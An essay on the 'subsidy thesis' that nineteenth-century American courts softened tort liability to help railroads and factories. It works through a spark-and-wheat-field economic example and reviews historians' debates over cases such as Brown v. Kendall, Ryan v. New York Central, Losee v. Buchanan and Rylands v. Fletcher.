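# Should liability law subsidize frontier AI development? The record of railroads, factories and later industries

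## What does it mean for liability law to subsidize an industry?

Tort law lets a person injured by someone else's conduct claim money from whoever caused the injury. It covers car crashes, polluted wells, defective drugs and, in the age of steam, fires that locomotives started in nearby fields. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, say its two purposes are to deter people from injuring others and to compensate those who are injured anyway. How much an industry pays under it depends on rules that judges and legislatures choose, and lenient rules can save the industry a great deal of money.

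Some historians argue that nineteenth-century American courts were deliberately lenient so that railroads and factories could grow at the expense of the people they injured. Other historians reject most or all of this claim, known as the subsidy thesis. Congress later limited the liability of several industries openly, by statute, and legislators now face proposals to limit or widen the liability of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All of these arguments depend on the meaning of "subsidy", which is harder to define for a liability rule than for a direct government payment.

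### What an injured person has to show

Suppose a farmer's wheat burns beside a railroad line. To win an ordinary tort claim, the farmer must show that the railroad owed a duty of care, that it breached this duty by a negligent act or omission, and that damages resulted, according to the South Carolina Bar's *Elements of Civil Causes of Action* (2021). Lawyers often split the last element into causation and damage, making four.

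Duty means that the railroad had a legal obligation to act reasonably toward its neighbors. Breach means that it failed to do so, say by running an engine without a spark arrester, a screen that catches embers in the smokestack. Causation means that the breach caused the fire. The claim fails if a farmhand's pipe started the fire, or if the ember would have got through a spark arrester anyway. Damage is the loss of the wheat, measured in money.

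Under a negligence rule, an injurer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that condition, so if a farmer shows that a railroad's sparks burned his wheat, the railroad pays however careful it was. In modern American law negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives, as the Harvard economist Steven Shavell explains in a survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Courts also generally require the activity to be uncommon, a restriction that Shavell opposes in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018).

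### One train and a field of wheat

Suppose that one run of a freight train earns the railroad $50 before anyone counts accidents. Sparks from the engine burn $100 of crops on average. For $10 a run the railroad can fit a spark arrester, which cuts the average loss to $60. The railroad looks only to its own money, and it can pay any judgment against it. (A company whose possible harms exceed its assets and insurance behaves differently.)

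With no liability, the railroad has no reason to spend the $10. It keeps $50, the farmers lose $100, and the run leaves society $50 poorer.

Under negligence, a court asks whether the railroad skipped a precaution worth taking. An arrester that costs $10 and saves $40 of wheat is worth buying, so a railroad without one would be careless and would owe for its fires. The railroad therefore fits the arrester and is left with a $40 profit. Because it has taken reasonable care, it owes nothing for the fires that still break out. Those fires cost the farmers $60, so society is $20 poorer.

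Under strict liability, the railroad pays for every fire. If it runs the train, its best option is to fit a spark arrester. It then earns $50, spends $10 on the arrester and pays $60 for the fire damage that still occurs. Because it would lose $20, it cancels the run.

Strict liability looks best so far, but railroads also made nearby land more valuable and could not always collect that gain through freight rates. Suppose the run brings $30 to landowners along the line. This is an external benefit, a gain to people who are not party to the activity, just as the burned wheat is an external cost.

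| Rule | What the railroad does | Railroad | Farmers | Net for society | Net with $30 land benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Runs without arrester | +$50 | −$100 | −$50 | −$20 |
| Negligence | Runs with arrester | +$40 | −$60 | −$20 | +$10 |
| Strict liability | Cancels the run | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With the $30 land benefit included, the run's benefits exceed its costs by $10. Strict liability still stops the run, because the railroad doesn't receive the $30. Negligence lets it go ahead. This is the economic case for sparing a young industry from strict liability, and it is correct on these numbers.

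The farmers still lose $60, though, while the railroad gains $40 and the landowners gain $30. If the railroad were strictly liable but received a $25 levy on the landowners, the train would still run, every farmer would be compensated, and the railroad and the landowners would each come out $5 ahead. The external benefit is a good reason to want the train, but making the farmers fund it needs some further argument.

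### Care and activity level

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) gives the general version of the example. It separates how carefully people do a risky thing from how much of it they do, which economists call the activity level. Under a negligence rule, drivers who take due care owe nothing to the pedestrians they still occasionally hit. So they consider only their own enjoyment when deciding how far to drive, even though each extra mile puts someone else at risk.

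The mathematics is short in the 2005 version. Let *z* be the number of runs, *b(z)* the railroad's total benefit from them, *x* the spending on care per run, *p(x)* the chance of a fire given that care, and *h* the harm from a fire. The social aim is to make *b(z) − z[x + p(x)h]* as large as possible. That calls for the level of care *x\** that minimizes *x + p(x)h*, and then for adding runs until the last one brings in exactly its full cost:

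*b′(z) = x\* + p(x\*)h*

Under strict liability the railroad pays for both care and fire damage, the two terms on the right, so the plan that is best for the railroad is also best for society. Under negligence it spends *x\** on care for each run and pays for no fire damage. It takes the right amount of care but adds runs until *b′(z) = x\**, which is too many.

In the spark example, *x\** is $10 and *p(x\*)h* is $60. Under strict liability, the railroad therefore runs only trains that earn at least $70, while under negligence it runs any train that earns at least $10. The $50 train runs only under negligence.

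Shavell's proof that strict liability is efficient counts benefits to the people who carry on or buy the activity, but not benefits to outsiders. Counting the $30 benefit to outsiders makes the right cutoff $40. Strict liability then wrongly stops runs that earn between $40 and $70, while negligence wrongly allows runs that earn between $10 and $40. Which mistake costs more depends on how many runs fall in each range, and that can't be determined from theory.

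Courts could in principle correct the negligence rule by asking whether the railroad ran too many trains, but they mostly don't. Shavell suggests this may be because a court would struggle to determine either the right number of trains or the actual number. The law review article *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* gives the everyday example of driving, where a court will ask how fast a driver was going but not whether the trip was worth making.

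Who ends up with the money also matters. Shavell uses taxis to show that in a competitive market, a negligence rule keeps accident losses out of the fare, so riders pay too little and take too many rides. Competing railroads would likewise pass the saving on to shippers. Victims also differ in how well they can protect themselves. Customers who know a risk count it as part of the price, and workers who know it can hold out for a wage that covers it, but this protection fails if they underestimate the danger. A farmer beside the line is a third party, someone with no contract with the company that caused the harm, and so has no price or wage to adjust.

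### When the victims respond

The 1980 result favors strict liability only when considering the injurer's choices, but farmers make choices too. If the railroad pays for all burned wheat, farmers have no reason to keep wheat away from the track. Courts can deny compensation to careless farmers, but a careful farmer may still plant too much in a bad place. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can get both activity levels right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss, and a liability rule can only divide that loss between them.

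Ronald Coase made a similar point twenty years earlier in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), also using locomotive sparks. He was answering the economist Arthur Pigou, who had used uncompensated fire damage as an example of a cost that railways impose on others. In Coase's example, running one train a day provides services worth $150 a year and costs the railway $50, while running two provides $250 and costs $100. Each train also burns $60 of crops a year. A railway that doesn't have to pay for the crops runs both trains, even though the second adds $100 of services at a total cost of $110 in running costs and burned crops.

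That would favor liability if farmers planted the same land either way. But a farmer who is paid the market price for burned wheat no longer minds whether it burns, so he cultivates land beside the track that would otherwise lie idle. Coase supposes that this doubles the burned crops. Even with a single train, the railway would then owe $120 in damages out of a margin of $100, so it would close. Using assumed figures for the value of the land, Coase finds that total production would be $20 a year higher if the railway were exempt from liability and kept running.

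The argument depends on the doubling, which is an assumption, and Coase concedes that other figures would favor liability. His warning about method still holds. Judging a liability rule requires comparing everything that happens under it with everything that happens under the alternative, including what the victims do.

### Other ways to shrink the bill

Negligence is only one way of reducing what an injurer pays. Galasso and Luo write a firm's expected profit from a technology as *b − rH*, where *b* is profit before liability, *r* is the probability of an injury, and *H* is the liability cost the firm should expect when an injury happens, allowing for the chance that nobody sues. Several kinds of rule lower *H*.

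A defense can defeat all or part of a claim even after the victim has proved its elements. Contributory negligence bars recovery by a victim who was also careless. A farmer who stacked dry hay against the track may get nothing, even if the railroad's engine had no spark arrester. Under the milder rule of comparative negligence, two careless parties share the loss. Assumption of risk bars recovery by a victim who accepted the danger, for example by taking a job that involved it.

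A no-duty rule bars claims by a whole class of victims, or for a whole class of harms, before a court considers whether the defendant was careless. If railroads owed no duty to the owners of crops near the track, those farmers would be in the top row of the table, and the railroads would remove their spark arresters unless other people's claims justified keeping them.

A damages cap lets victims sue but limits what they can recover, as some states do for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases. A loose cap leads to more trains running, and a tight one also makes each train more dangerous. Suppose strict liability applies to the $50 train, but a cap means that the railroad pays on average only half the value of what it burns. The railroad clears $10 with the arrester and nothing without it, so it fits the arrester and runs the train. If its share of the loss falls below a quarter,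 the arrester saves it less in damages than the $10 the device costs, so it runs the train without one.

An immunity removes liability altogether for some defendant or some kind of harm. In practice, immunities are often partial and complicated. In England, as Coase recounts, a railway that Parliament had authorized to use steam engines was liable for fires only if it had been negligent. An act of 1905 let farmers claim for burned crops again, but only for losses up to £100 (later £200), and only if they gave the railway written notice within seven days.

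### Compared with what?

Each of these devices lowers what the industry pays relative to some other rule, and whether it counts as a subsidy depends on which rule it is compared with. In the example, negligence costs the farmers $60 a run more than strict liability would. Compared with no liability, however, negligence burdens the railroad, costing it $10 a run and saving the farmers $40.

One possible baseline is the earlier law, but it can be hard to establish, as the English law on fires started by railway sparks shows. Coase treated the railways' protection as an exemption that the legislature had deliberately granted. The legal historian A. W. Brian Simpson (1996) reviewed the cases and found no settled rule from which the railways could have been exempted. In 1860 a court held for the first time that a railway running under an act of Parliament was liable for fires only if negligent.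 No court held that a railway without such authority was strictly liable until 1868. Before the nineteenth century, juries had largely set the standard themselves. The 1860 decision therefore looks like a favor to the railways if the historian starts from strict liability, but like an ordinary application of the law if the historian starts from negligence. The judges could not have stayed neutral by doing nothing, because, as Simpson points out, strict liability, negligence and no liability each favor one side.

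Subsidy could also be measured against the efficient rule. Without the land benefit, a negligence rule leaves a train running that should stop, which can fairly be called a subsidy. With the benefit, the negligence rule produces the efficient outcome, so efficiency alone gives no ground for complaint and gives the farmers no right to payment. Shavell expressly sets distribution aside and adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. The 2005 survey notes that injurers and victims would all behave ideally if injurers paid the state for the harm and victims bore their own losses.

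The last candidate is the just rule. The Columbia Law Review article *The Domain of Torts* describes a school of thought on which people owe compensation when they impose a nonreciprocal risk, one well beyond the ordinary risks that neighbors impose on each other. The farmers' wheat poses no such risk to the railroad, so on this view the railroad owes the $60 whatever the social total. An 1873 New York opinion, *Losee v. Buchanan*, took the opposite position. It held that society must have factories and railroads, and that a neighbor harmed without fault "receives his compensation for such damage by the general good". In the spark example the general good is $30 and the farmers lose $60, so they would lose money even if they owned all the land that rose in value. The judge's reasoning works only if the benefits are large and reach the people harmed.

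### Intent and effect

A court can also subsidize an industry without meaning to. The historian Morton Horwitz made the stronger claim, as Wahl summarizes it, that judges deliberately redesigned the common law in the early 1800s to favor commerce and entrepreneurs over farmers, workers and consumers. Evidence that a subsidy was intended has to come from what judges wrote and knew. The passage from *Losee* is such evidence, because the court openly gives industry's usefulness as a reason for denying the plaintiff's claim.

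A liability rule can be a subsidy by effect even if nobody intended it to help an industry. A judge might adopt a negligence rule out of sincere belief that only people at fault should pay, and the farmers would still lose their $60. The evidence for this kind of subsidy is in verdicts, settlements and unpaid losses.

A rule meant to subsidize an industry can also fail to do so. At the 1857 trial in the case that led to the 1860 ruling, Baron Bramwell, a judge who thought industry should bear its own costs, told the jury that a company running dangerous engines must pay for the damage whatever precautions it took. Simpson reads Bramwell as saying that the fire itself proved negligence. A higher court rejected the instruction, but where juries still reason as he did, a railroad pays for nearly every fire, even though the rule formally excuses careful railroads.

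## Did American courts soften the law to help railroads and factories?

Most accounts of the subsidy thesis start with Horwitz, but two other scholars published versions of it before him. The three disagree about what the law was before the railroads, so evidence that refutes one version may not refute another.

### Gregory, Friedman and Horwitz

Charles Gregory, a torts scholar, raised the idea in a 1951 article, *Trespass to Negligence to Absolute Liability*. Lemuel Shaw, the Massachusetts chief justice, had written the opinion in *Brown v. Kendall* (1850) that became the classic American statement of the negligence rule. Gregory believed that the older common law had made people pay for injuries they directly inflicted, careless or not. He suspected that Shaw wanted to make risky enterprise safer for investors, and he described the result as a judicial subsidy to young industries. He admitted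 that this was speculation. His best evidence was that Shaw had also helped establish the fellow-servant rule, which spared employers from paying when one worker's carelessness injured another.

Lawrence Friedman's *A History of American Law* (1973) gives a different account of the earlier law. In Friedman's account, tort law hardly existed before the middle of the nineteenth century, so courts had no strict rule to dismantle, and they never seriously considered making industry pay for every accident. Kaczorowski (1990), in *The Common-Law Background of Nineteenth-Century Tort Law*, quotes Friedman as attributing modern negligence to "the age of engines and machines". Judges feared that strict liability would ruin businesses, so they settled on ordinary care "to limit damages to some moderate measure". The subsidy Friedman describes came from courts choosing not to impose a liability they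 could have created.

Horwitz's *The Transformation of American Law* (1977) makes the boldest claim, that strict liability was in place by 1800 and judges then dismantled it. Lawyers had been pleading "negligence" for centuries, which is an obvious difficulty for this claim. Horwitz replies that the word used to mean failing to perform an existing duty, for whatever reason, rather than carelessness.

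Kaczorowski describes an English case from 1750 which shows that "negligence" could have this meaning. A shipmaster agreed to carry some metal hardware. Rats gnawed holes in the ship's bottom, water came in and the hardware rusted. The owner pleaded negligence, but the shipmaster showed that he had taken all possible care, and the jury sided with him. The judges ordered a new trial because "every thing is a negligence in a carrier" unless the law excuses it, and the law excused only acts of God and of the king's enemies. But carriers of goods were a special class, whom English courts had held strictly liable since at least the early seventeenth century. The case doesn't show that courts applied the same rule to a man who knocked someone down in the street.

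Horwitz also disagreed with Gregory about how the old law worked. English procedure had separate forms of lawsuit for direct and indirect injuries. Someone hit by a log thrown into the road sued in "trespass", while someone who later tripped over the log sued in "case". Gregory shared the usual view that trespass carried strict liability while case required negligence. Horwitz rejected that division, as the legal scholar Grant Gilmore noted in a review, *From Tort to Contract* (1977). If suits in case carried strict liability too, nineteenth-century courts had far more of it to remove.

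Horwitz says the judges who removed it were providing "substantial subsidies for those who undertook schemes of economic development". He sees accident law as part of a broader change. He argues that property law shifted in the same years from protecting an owner's undisturbed enjoyment of land to favoring whoever would put the land to productive use.

Why would business want help from judges, when legislatures could simply vote it money? Horwitz's answer is that a tax is conspicuous. It names a sum and a payer, and people fight over it. In the wheat-field example, a special tax of $60 a run on farmers would have caused an uproar, but choosing negligence over strict liability costs them just as much and no budget records it. (The legal scholar Richard Epstein later disputed this argument.)

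### *Brown v. Kendall*: a blow from a stick

Gregory and Horwitz both stress a case that had nothing to do with industry. When Kendall's and Brown's dogs were fighting, Kendall raised a stick to separate them and accidentally hit Brown in the eye. The trial judge told the jury that if Kendall had no duty to step in, he had to pay unless he proved he had used extraordinary care.

In *Brown v. Kendall*, Shaw rejected these instructions and ordered a new trial. Kendall owed only ordinary care, the care that prudent and cautious people would use in the circumstances. A man firing a gun on an open marsh needs less care than a man firing one in a town. Brown had to prove that Kendall fell short of that standard, and would lose if his own carelessness had contributed to the injury.

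The change was smaller than the thesis requires. The trial judge's rule already let Kendall escape liability by proving great care, so it was not strict liability either. Shaw allowed that by "extraordinary" the judge might have meant only the added care that a dangerous situation calls for, in which case the two agreed on how much care was required. But Shaw thought the judge was clearly wrong to put the burden of proof on Kendall. Shifting that burden to plaintiffs was still a real gain for defendants, because the side with the burden loses when nobody can establish how an accident happened, and after a train wreck the railroad holds most of the evidence.

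Shaw gave no economic reason for this, and his opinion does not mention railroads, factories or growth. He reasoned from earlier cases and from a treatise by the Harvard professor Simon Greenleaf. He said that judges who seemed to impose liability for any direct blow had only been deciding which form of lawsuit to use. Evidence of an industrial motive has to come from his other decisions or from the fact that Massachusetts was industrializing at the time. Open Casebook's *Notes* on the case, by the law professors John Fabian Witt and Karen Tani, list other possible motives, including the moral view that only people who act wrongfully should have to pay.

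### *Ryan v. New York Central*: the second house

In July 1854 a New York Central engine set fire to the railroad's woodshed in Syracuse because it was carelessly handled or in bad repair. The fire spread to a house 130 feet away and burned it down along with several others. The owner, Ryan, sued the railroad. The trial judge threw out the claim, and in 1866 New York's highest court agreed.

In *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co.*, Hunt assumed the railroad had been careless but ruled that the damage was too "remote" for Ryan to recover. He reasoned that a building will probably burn if sparks land on it, but whether the fire then reaches the next building depends on the heat, the wind and the neighbors' building materials. He also argued that if the owner of the second house could recover, so could the owner of the third, and so on down the street.

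The ruling drew a strange line. Hunt accepted that a railroad must pay when its sparks fall directly on a house, but Ryan got nothing because the railroad's shed caught fire first. The spread of the fire wasn't much of a surprise either, since Hunt conceded that fires spread this way fairly often.

Hunt's practical reasons were more persuasive. He argued that one careless moment could burn down a neighborhood and cause more damage than any private fortune could cover. A homeowner could insure his own house, but he could not insure his neighbors' houses against a fire he caused, because he had no legal interest in them. If Ryan could sue, insurers that had paid other owners could take over those owners' claims and sue as well. Hunt also pointed to the Harpers, wealthy New York publishers whose printing works burned down after a workman threw a lighted match into a vat of camphene, a lamp fuel.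 The fire destroyed much other property, and Hunt found no record that anyone had sued the Harpers for it.

These reasons are economic, but they are not about growth. Hunt wrote of cities full of wood, coal and gas, and of homes with servants and children. He never said that railroads needed protection, but his result fits the subsidy thesis better than Shaw's does. A sincere belief that the careless should pay and the careful should not could explain *Brown v. Kendall*, but it can't explain *Ryan*, where a careless railroad burned down a man's house and owed him nothing.

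Pennsylvania's high court did much the same. American Heritage's *Suing The Railroad* describes a fire that a Pennsylvania Railroad coal tender started at a depot and that spread for several blocks. A jury held the company liable for all the damage, but the court limited its liability to the nearest buildings. In New York, the doctrine soon weakened. Six years after *Ryan*, in *Webb v. R., W. & O.R.R. Co*, the same court held a railroad liable for a fire that spread from its property to the land next door. Folger wrote that such liability was "not a novel proposition". By 1891, the New York Supreme Court, a lower court despite its name, remarked that later decisions had treated *Ryan* "very gingerly".

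### *Rylands v. Fletcher*: the English alternative

English judges meanwhile moved toward strict liability. The owners of a Lancashire mill built a reservoir, not knowing that it sat on old mine shafts. When they filled it, the water burst down the shafts and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The mill owners had not been careless themselves, but they lost in an appeal court in 1866 and again in the House of Lords, Britain's highest court, in 1868. Justice Colin Blackburn held in the appeal court that a person who brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it there at his peril. The neighbor had done nothing wrong, and there would have been no danger if the mill owners had not brought the water in.

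Britain had industrialized before the United States, so *Rylands* is evidence against the claim that an industrial economy forces judges to adopt negligence. It is limited evidence, because both parties were industrial businesses, and a ruling for the reservoir's owners would have been a ruling against the mine's operator. Blackburn also excluded traffic from the rule. He said that people on or beside a highway accept unavoidable risks and must prove carelessness if a vehicle or a runaway horse injures them.

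### *Losee v. Buchanan*: the boiler next door

Two American courts rejected *Rylands* in 1873, and their opinions contain the best direct evidence for the subsidy thesis. The New York case, *Losee v. Buchanan*, began when a steam boiler at a paper mill in Schuylerville exploded and landed on Losee's neighboring property. Losee sued the company and two of its directors, arguing that throwing a boiler onto someone's land is a trespass however carefully the boiler was maintained.

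Earl disagreed in the final appeal, *Losee v. Buchanan*. Much of his opinion reviews precedents on dams, fires, sparks and collisions, most of which required proof of fault. He also thought it illogical to compensate Losee for a broken building without proof of negligence when a person maimed by the same explosion would have to prove it. But the opinion also contains the passage about compensation by the general good, which appeals openly to economic need: "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads." Earl also counted the neighbors' freedom to put the same things on their own land as compensation, though that freedom is of little use to someone who doesn't want a boiler.

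The jury had found the paper company negligent, though accounts of this passage tend to leave that out. The jury cleared only the two directors, and the appeal was about whether they should pay without proof of fault. The most famous defense of industry in American tort law therefore protected the directors but left the verdict against the company in place.

Earl did not free industry from strict liability altogether, either. In an earlier New York case, a canal company's blasting had thrown rock onto a nearby house, and the court made the company pay without proof of carelessness. Earl approved of that decision, even though he listed canals among the things society must have. He reasoned that the flying rock was a necessary result of the company's work, while the boiler explosion was an accident.

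Losee fared worse against the Clutes, who had built the boiler. In *Losee v. Clute*, Lott noted testimony that they had used poor iron and knew the boiler would stand close to houses and shops. The court still ruled for them because they had contracted only with the paper company and so owed Losee no duty. This no-duty rule protected careless manufacturers more than anything in Earl's opinion did.

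Courts still use Earl's reasoning. In *Parsons v. Crown Disposal* (1997), a California court repeated that operating "socially beneficial machinery" in a regular and necessary way breaches no duty of care, even if someone gets hurt. *The Domain of Torts* quotes the decision beside the *Losee* passage.

### *Brown v. Collins*: the lamp post

The New Hampshire case arose from a minor accident. According to Quimbee's case brief, *Brown v. Collins*, Collins had stopped a wagonload of grain near a railroad track when a passing locomotive frightened the horses. They bolted, threw Collins from his seat and smashed a stone lamp post on Brown's land. Brown sued Collins, not the railroad.

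In *Brown v. Collins*, Doe could have decided the case on the ground that Collins had lost control through no fault of his own, but he went on to attack *Rylands* at length. He argued that anything a person brings onto land can escape, so under Blackburn's rule a man who lights a fire in his own hearth with the utmost care risks ruin if one spark sets the neighborhood alight. Doe said that making the man pay would only replace one suffering person with another, and that the law needs a reason to do that.

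Doe then argued that the old strict rules about fire and straying cattle dated from before England had taken up the "modern, progressive, industrial pursuits" that the common law encourages. Extending them now, he reasoned, would put "so serious an obstacle in the way of progress" that they could not be sound law. Doe came closer here to admitting the motive that Horwitz alleges than any other judge in these cases. A later New Hampshire court read his opinion the same way in *Moore v. Berlin Mills*, where it treated the English rule's unsuitability to modern industry as reason enough to reject it.

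Doe knew that policy could also favor strict liability. He quotes an article by Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., the future Supreme Court justice, which explains *Rylands* as a judgment that people who take up unusually dangerous work should bear the risk themselves. New Hampshire's legislature did not share Doe's worry about obstacles, at least for railroads. In *Rowell v. Railroad* (1876), the court applied a state statute that made railroads liable for all fire damage from their engines.

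### What the thesis would have to prove

Horwitz's version, and to a lesser degree Gregory's, depends on there having been an earlier rule stricter than negligence. Kaczorowski doubts that anyone will ever settle whether the original standard was strict liability or fault, because judges before the nineteenth century seldom had to choose between them. But he finds a system based on fault in place by the eighteenth century, before the factories, and some of the evidence is far older. In a 1374 case about a surgeon who had made a patient's wounded hand worse, the chief justice compared the surgeon to a farrier, who he said should not be held guilty if he did all he could and the horse failed to recover.

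Friedman can accept all of that, but his version relies on a questionable baseline. Witt and Tani note that personal injury lawsuits were remarkably rare before 1850. They favor the view, which they credit to the law professor Robert Rabin among others, that *Brown v. Kendall* marks the start of modern liability and the decline of an older system in which many defendants were immune because of their status. If that is right, negligence was a new burden on industry, and was a subsidy only when compared with a strict rule that American courts had never generally applied.

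The thesis also requires a lasting change in the rules. New York and New Hampshire emphatically rejected *Rylands*, but their position did not represent the country for long. Iowa adopted *Rylands* in 1886. By the end of the century, California's supreme court had said that American authorities followed it "with hardly an exception", a statement Shugerman (2000), in *The Floodgates of Strict Liability*, judges more right than wrong. If courts rejected strict liability to protect industry, many changed their minds while industry was still growing fast.

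The dates of the opinions fit poorly with Horwitz's account of judges' motives. He argues that business groups had largely finished remaking the law by about 1850, and that judges then hid the policy choices behind a show of neutral logic. But Shaw cited only legal authority in his 1850 opinion, and the two opinions in which judges openly pleaded for industry date from 1873, when judges were supposedly concealing such motives. Horwitz could answer that Shaw kept quiet because the subsidy worked best unseen. If silence and candor both count as evidence of the motive, though, the opinions can't test whether judges had it.

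Other motives fit the record about as well. Smith (1977), reviewing *The Transformation of American Law*, thought Horwitz gave too little weight to ideas, institutions and chance. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, accepts that courts moved from strict liability to negligence but attributes the change to the machines themselves. Locomotives hurt people far more badly than horses or falling timber had, so railroads faced more total liability, and judges also valued what railroads did for society. Gifford's account drops the class motive but keeps much of the rest of Horwitz's. A judge who lowers a railroad's liability because railroads are useful is subsidizing it on purpose, whether or not he wants to favor its owners.

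Kaczorowski adds that English judges had for centuries been adjusting tort rules to serve public policy. On that view, it was ordinary for Earl and Doe to ask what the community needed, though their answer favored industry more than Blackburn's did.

The last thing to prove is that injured people went unpaid and companies kept the money. Smith objected that entrepreneurs could profit without making anyone else worse off, and pointed to evidence that farmers, workers and consumers shared in rising living standards before the Civil War. But a rise in average living standards did not compensate a man whose house had burned down. Appellate opinions are poor evidence of who went unpaid, because they state rules and seldom reveal how juries applied them. The Schuylerville jury, for example, found the paper company careless under the same rule that Earl defended. Gary Schwartz, who read the nineteenth-century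 appellate tort decisions of five states, concluded that their courts had not favored railroads or other enterprises.

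## Do the court records bear out the subsidy thesis?

Much of the argument so far rests on a few well-known opinions, which may be well known because they are unusual. Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, tried to avoid this problem by reading every tort opinion from the courts he studied. *Tort Law and the Economy in Nineteenth-Century America* (1981) covers the supreme courts of New Hampshire and California in the nineteenth century, and *The Character of Early American Tort Law* (1989) covers South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware up to 1860.

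Other scholars have studied trial court dockets and even one streetcar company's payment records, rather than appeals court decisions. Their findings are much less flattering to the legal system, though they don't simply confirm Horwitz's thesis.

### What Schwartz found

Horwitz's thesis assumes that judges dismantled an existing regime of strict liability. Schwartz reexamined the cases Horwitz had cited and concluded that neither they nor the New Hampshire opinions from 1800 to 1850 showed such a regime. Rabin thinks Schwartz mostly read the record correctly, though his admiring review, *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz* (2002), has one large reservation.

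Schwartz also examined how rigorously courts applied the negligence rule. Negligence can favor companies if judges accept sloppy work as reasonable care or dismiss claims over a victim's small mistake. He found that courts demanded a lot of care from railroads and other companies, and were reluctant to rule victims contributorily negligent "as a matter of law", which would have defeated their claims without letting a jury decide the point.

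In the three states of the 1989 study, Schwartz found many cases in which courts went further still. They held common carriers (businesses that carry goods or passengers for anyone who pays) to a standard between negligence and strict liability. Rabin calls this standard "negligence plus".

Schwartz admitted two exceptions. Courts were hard on injured workers, and they protected government bodies from suit. He left both unexplained in 1981, but in 1989 he offered a theory about the workers. He suggested that judges pitied sailors, who were plainly poor, and identified with railroad passengers, who were people like themselves. Railroad workers were too well off to pity and too far below the judges socially to identify with. Rabin finds this strained. He points out that courts would surely have treated an off-duty brakeman hit by a train in the street like any other pedestrian, so something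 about the employment contract must have made the difference.

Schwartz's evidence counts against only part of the subsidy thesis. In terms of the wheat-field example, it indicates that courts did insist on the spark arrester, which is a serious problem for the claim that they adopted a weak version of negligence to help industry. But even the most demanding negligence rule leaves the farmers uncompensated for $60 of burned wheat. Friedman's complaint was that courts never considered charging industry for that $60, and a finding that they enforced negligence strictly does not answer it.

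### Did he choose the right states?

Schwartz chose California partly because it was his own state and partly because its courts later became leaders in tort law. He thought earlier historians had given too much attention to New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania. California's supreme court decided almost nothing before 1860, so the 1989 study used older states to cover the early decades.

Rabin questions Schwartz's choice of states. California's factories came late, although its mines and railroads came sooner, and the reason for picking Delaware isn't obvious. But he doesn't think the problem is fatal, because state courts were independent of each other and no set of states could represent a country that was industrializing so unevenly. That is a fair defense, but it also means that finding no subsidy in these five states doesn't rule it out in the others. *Ryan* and *Losee*, two of the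 best cases for the thesis, both came from New York, which isn't one of the five. New Hampshire is, and it supplied *Brown v. Collins*, so at least one court whose chief authority on progress was Doe still comes out well in Schwartz's full count.

The legal historian Thomas Russell was a much harsher critic. In *Historical Study of Personal Injury Litigation*, Russell (1991) objected that all three added states were slave states. South Carolina supplied most of the cases, and he compared testing the subsidy thesis there to studying maritime law in Kansas. From 1820 until the Civil War, most of the state's people were slaves, and its money went into land and slaves more than into industry. It had a pioneering railroad in 1830 but only about 1,000 miles of track by 1860, when New York had more than 2,600.

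Excluding the slave cases also shrinks the sample. Of South Carolina's 18 appellate decisions on personal injury before 1860, 14 involved injuries to slaves, as did one of Maryland's five. Schwartz treated these separately, which leaves four personal injury decisions from each state, although he also had cases about damaged property. He found that judges held railroads to high standards in the slave cases. But the owner was normally the one who sued and collected, so these rulings protected slaveholders' investments and are poor evidence that courts sympathized with the injured.

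*State v. Tupper* (1838), one of Schwartz's South Carolina cases, is also weaker evidence than it looks. The appeals court ruled against a railroad that ran steam engines toward the Charleston city line, and Schwartz took the ruling as a sign that the court leaned toward strict liability. Russell explains it by the railroad's charter. The legislature had let the company lay track beyond Line Street on condition that no steam engine used it. The company used steam there anyway, and a jury returned a guilty verdict on what the appeals court called an indictment. The crew's care made no difference, because the company had no right to run the engine there. Schwartz himself had noted that the case was closer to a public nuisance action than to an ordinary tort suit.

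The case still offers him some support. The judge, Richardson, praised railroads for their "incalculable value to commerce" but also warned that they could become tyrants if courts excused their wrongs. Earl and Doe valued industry too but concluded that the law should go easier on it, so enthusiasm for railroads evidently didn't determine how a judge would rule.

### The older law

Kaczorowski's work on the earlier English cases undercuts Horwitz's starting point. He also devised a test that doesn't depend on which states a historian picks. He reasoned that if judges rewrote tort law to promote growth, they should have rewritten it for railroads, the century's most important business. Railroads were common carriers, and the law of common carriers was old and well documented, so Kaczorowski traced it from seventeenth-century England to the United States of about 1850.

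He found continuity where the thesis predicts a break. The big change in the law on lost or damaged freight came around 1600, two centuries too early for the thesis, and it was in the opposite direction, from ordinary care to strict liability. Suits in which a victim accused a stranger of failing to guard against a foreseeable injury mostly emerged in the last quarter of the seventeenth century and were also established well before the first locomotive.

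The freight evidence is less damaging to Horwitz than it seems. Rail shippers were often merchants, a group he thinks the courts favored, so a judge who wanted to promote commerce had good reason to make railroads pay for lost cargo. The evidence on strangers is a better test of his thesis, because he argues that the courts sacrificed them.

Peter Karsten's *Heart versus Head* (1997) goes further in defending the judges. Karsten denies that people suing for negligence in the nineteenth century faced new obstacles. He argues that judges mostly followed inherited rules, even harsh ones, and that when they broke with precedent they tended to do so out of sympathy for the injured. The turntable rule is an example of such a break. In *Railroad Co. v. Stout* (1873), a six-year-old boy hurt himself while playing on a railroad turntable, a rotating platform for turning engines around. He was trespassing,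 which would usually have ended his case. The US Supreme Court held the railroad liable anyway, because it should have expected children to play there and could have locked the turntable cheaply.

Karsten's claim covers only new obstacles, but an obstacle that courts inherited keeps a victim from collecting just as effectively as one they invented. If the inherited rules were harsh, Karsten could be right about the judges' motives and victims could still have gone unpaid.

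### Efficiency as a rival explanation

The court's reasoning in *Stout* resembles what Richard Posner, a law professor and later a federal judge, thought he saw throughout the case law. For *A Theory of Negligence* (1972), Posner read a sample of American appellate opinions from 1875 to 1905. He concluded that judges had been applying roughly the test an economist would recommend. They held a defendant negligent for omitting a precaution if it would have cost less than the accidents it would have prevented, but not if it would have cost more. On this view, courts never set out to spare industry or to punish it.

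This is the same test as in the wheat-field example, and it has the same gaps. Under it, too many trains run, and the farmers bear the loss from the fires that still occur.

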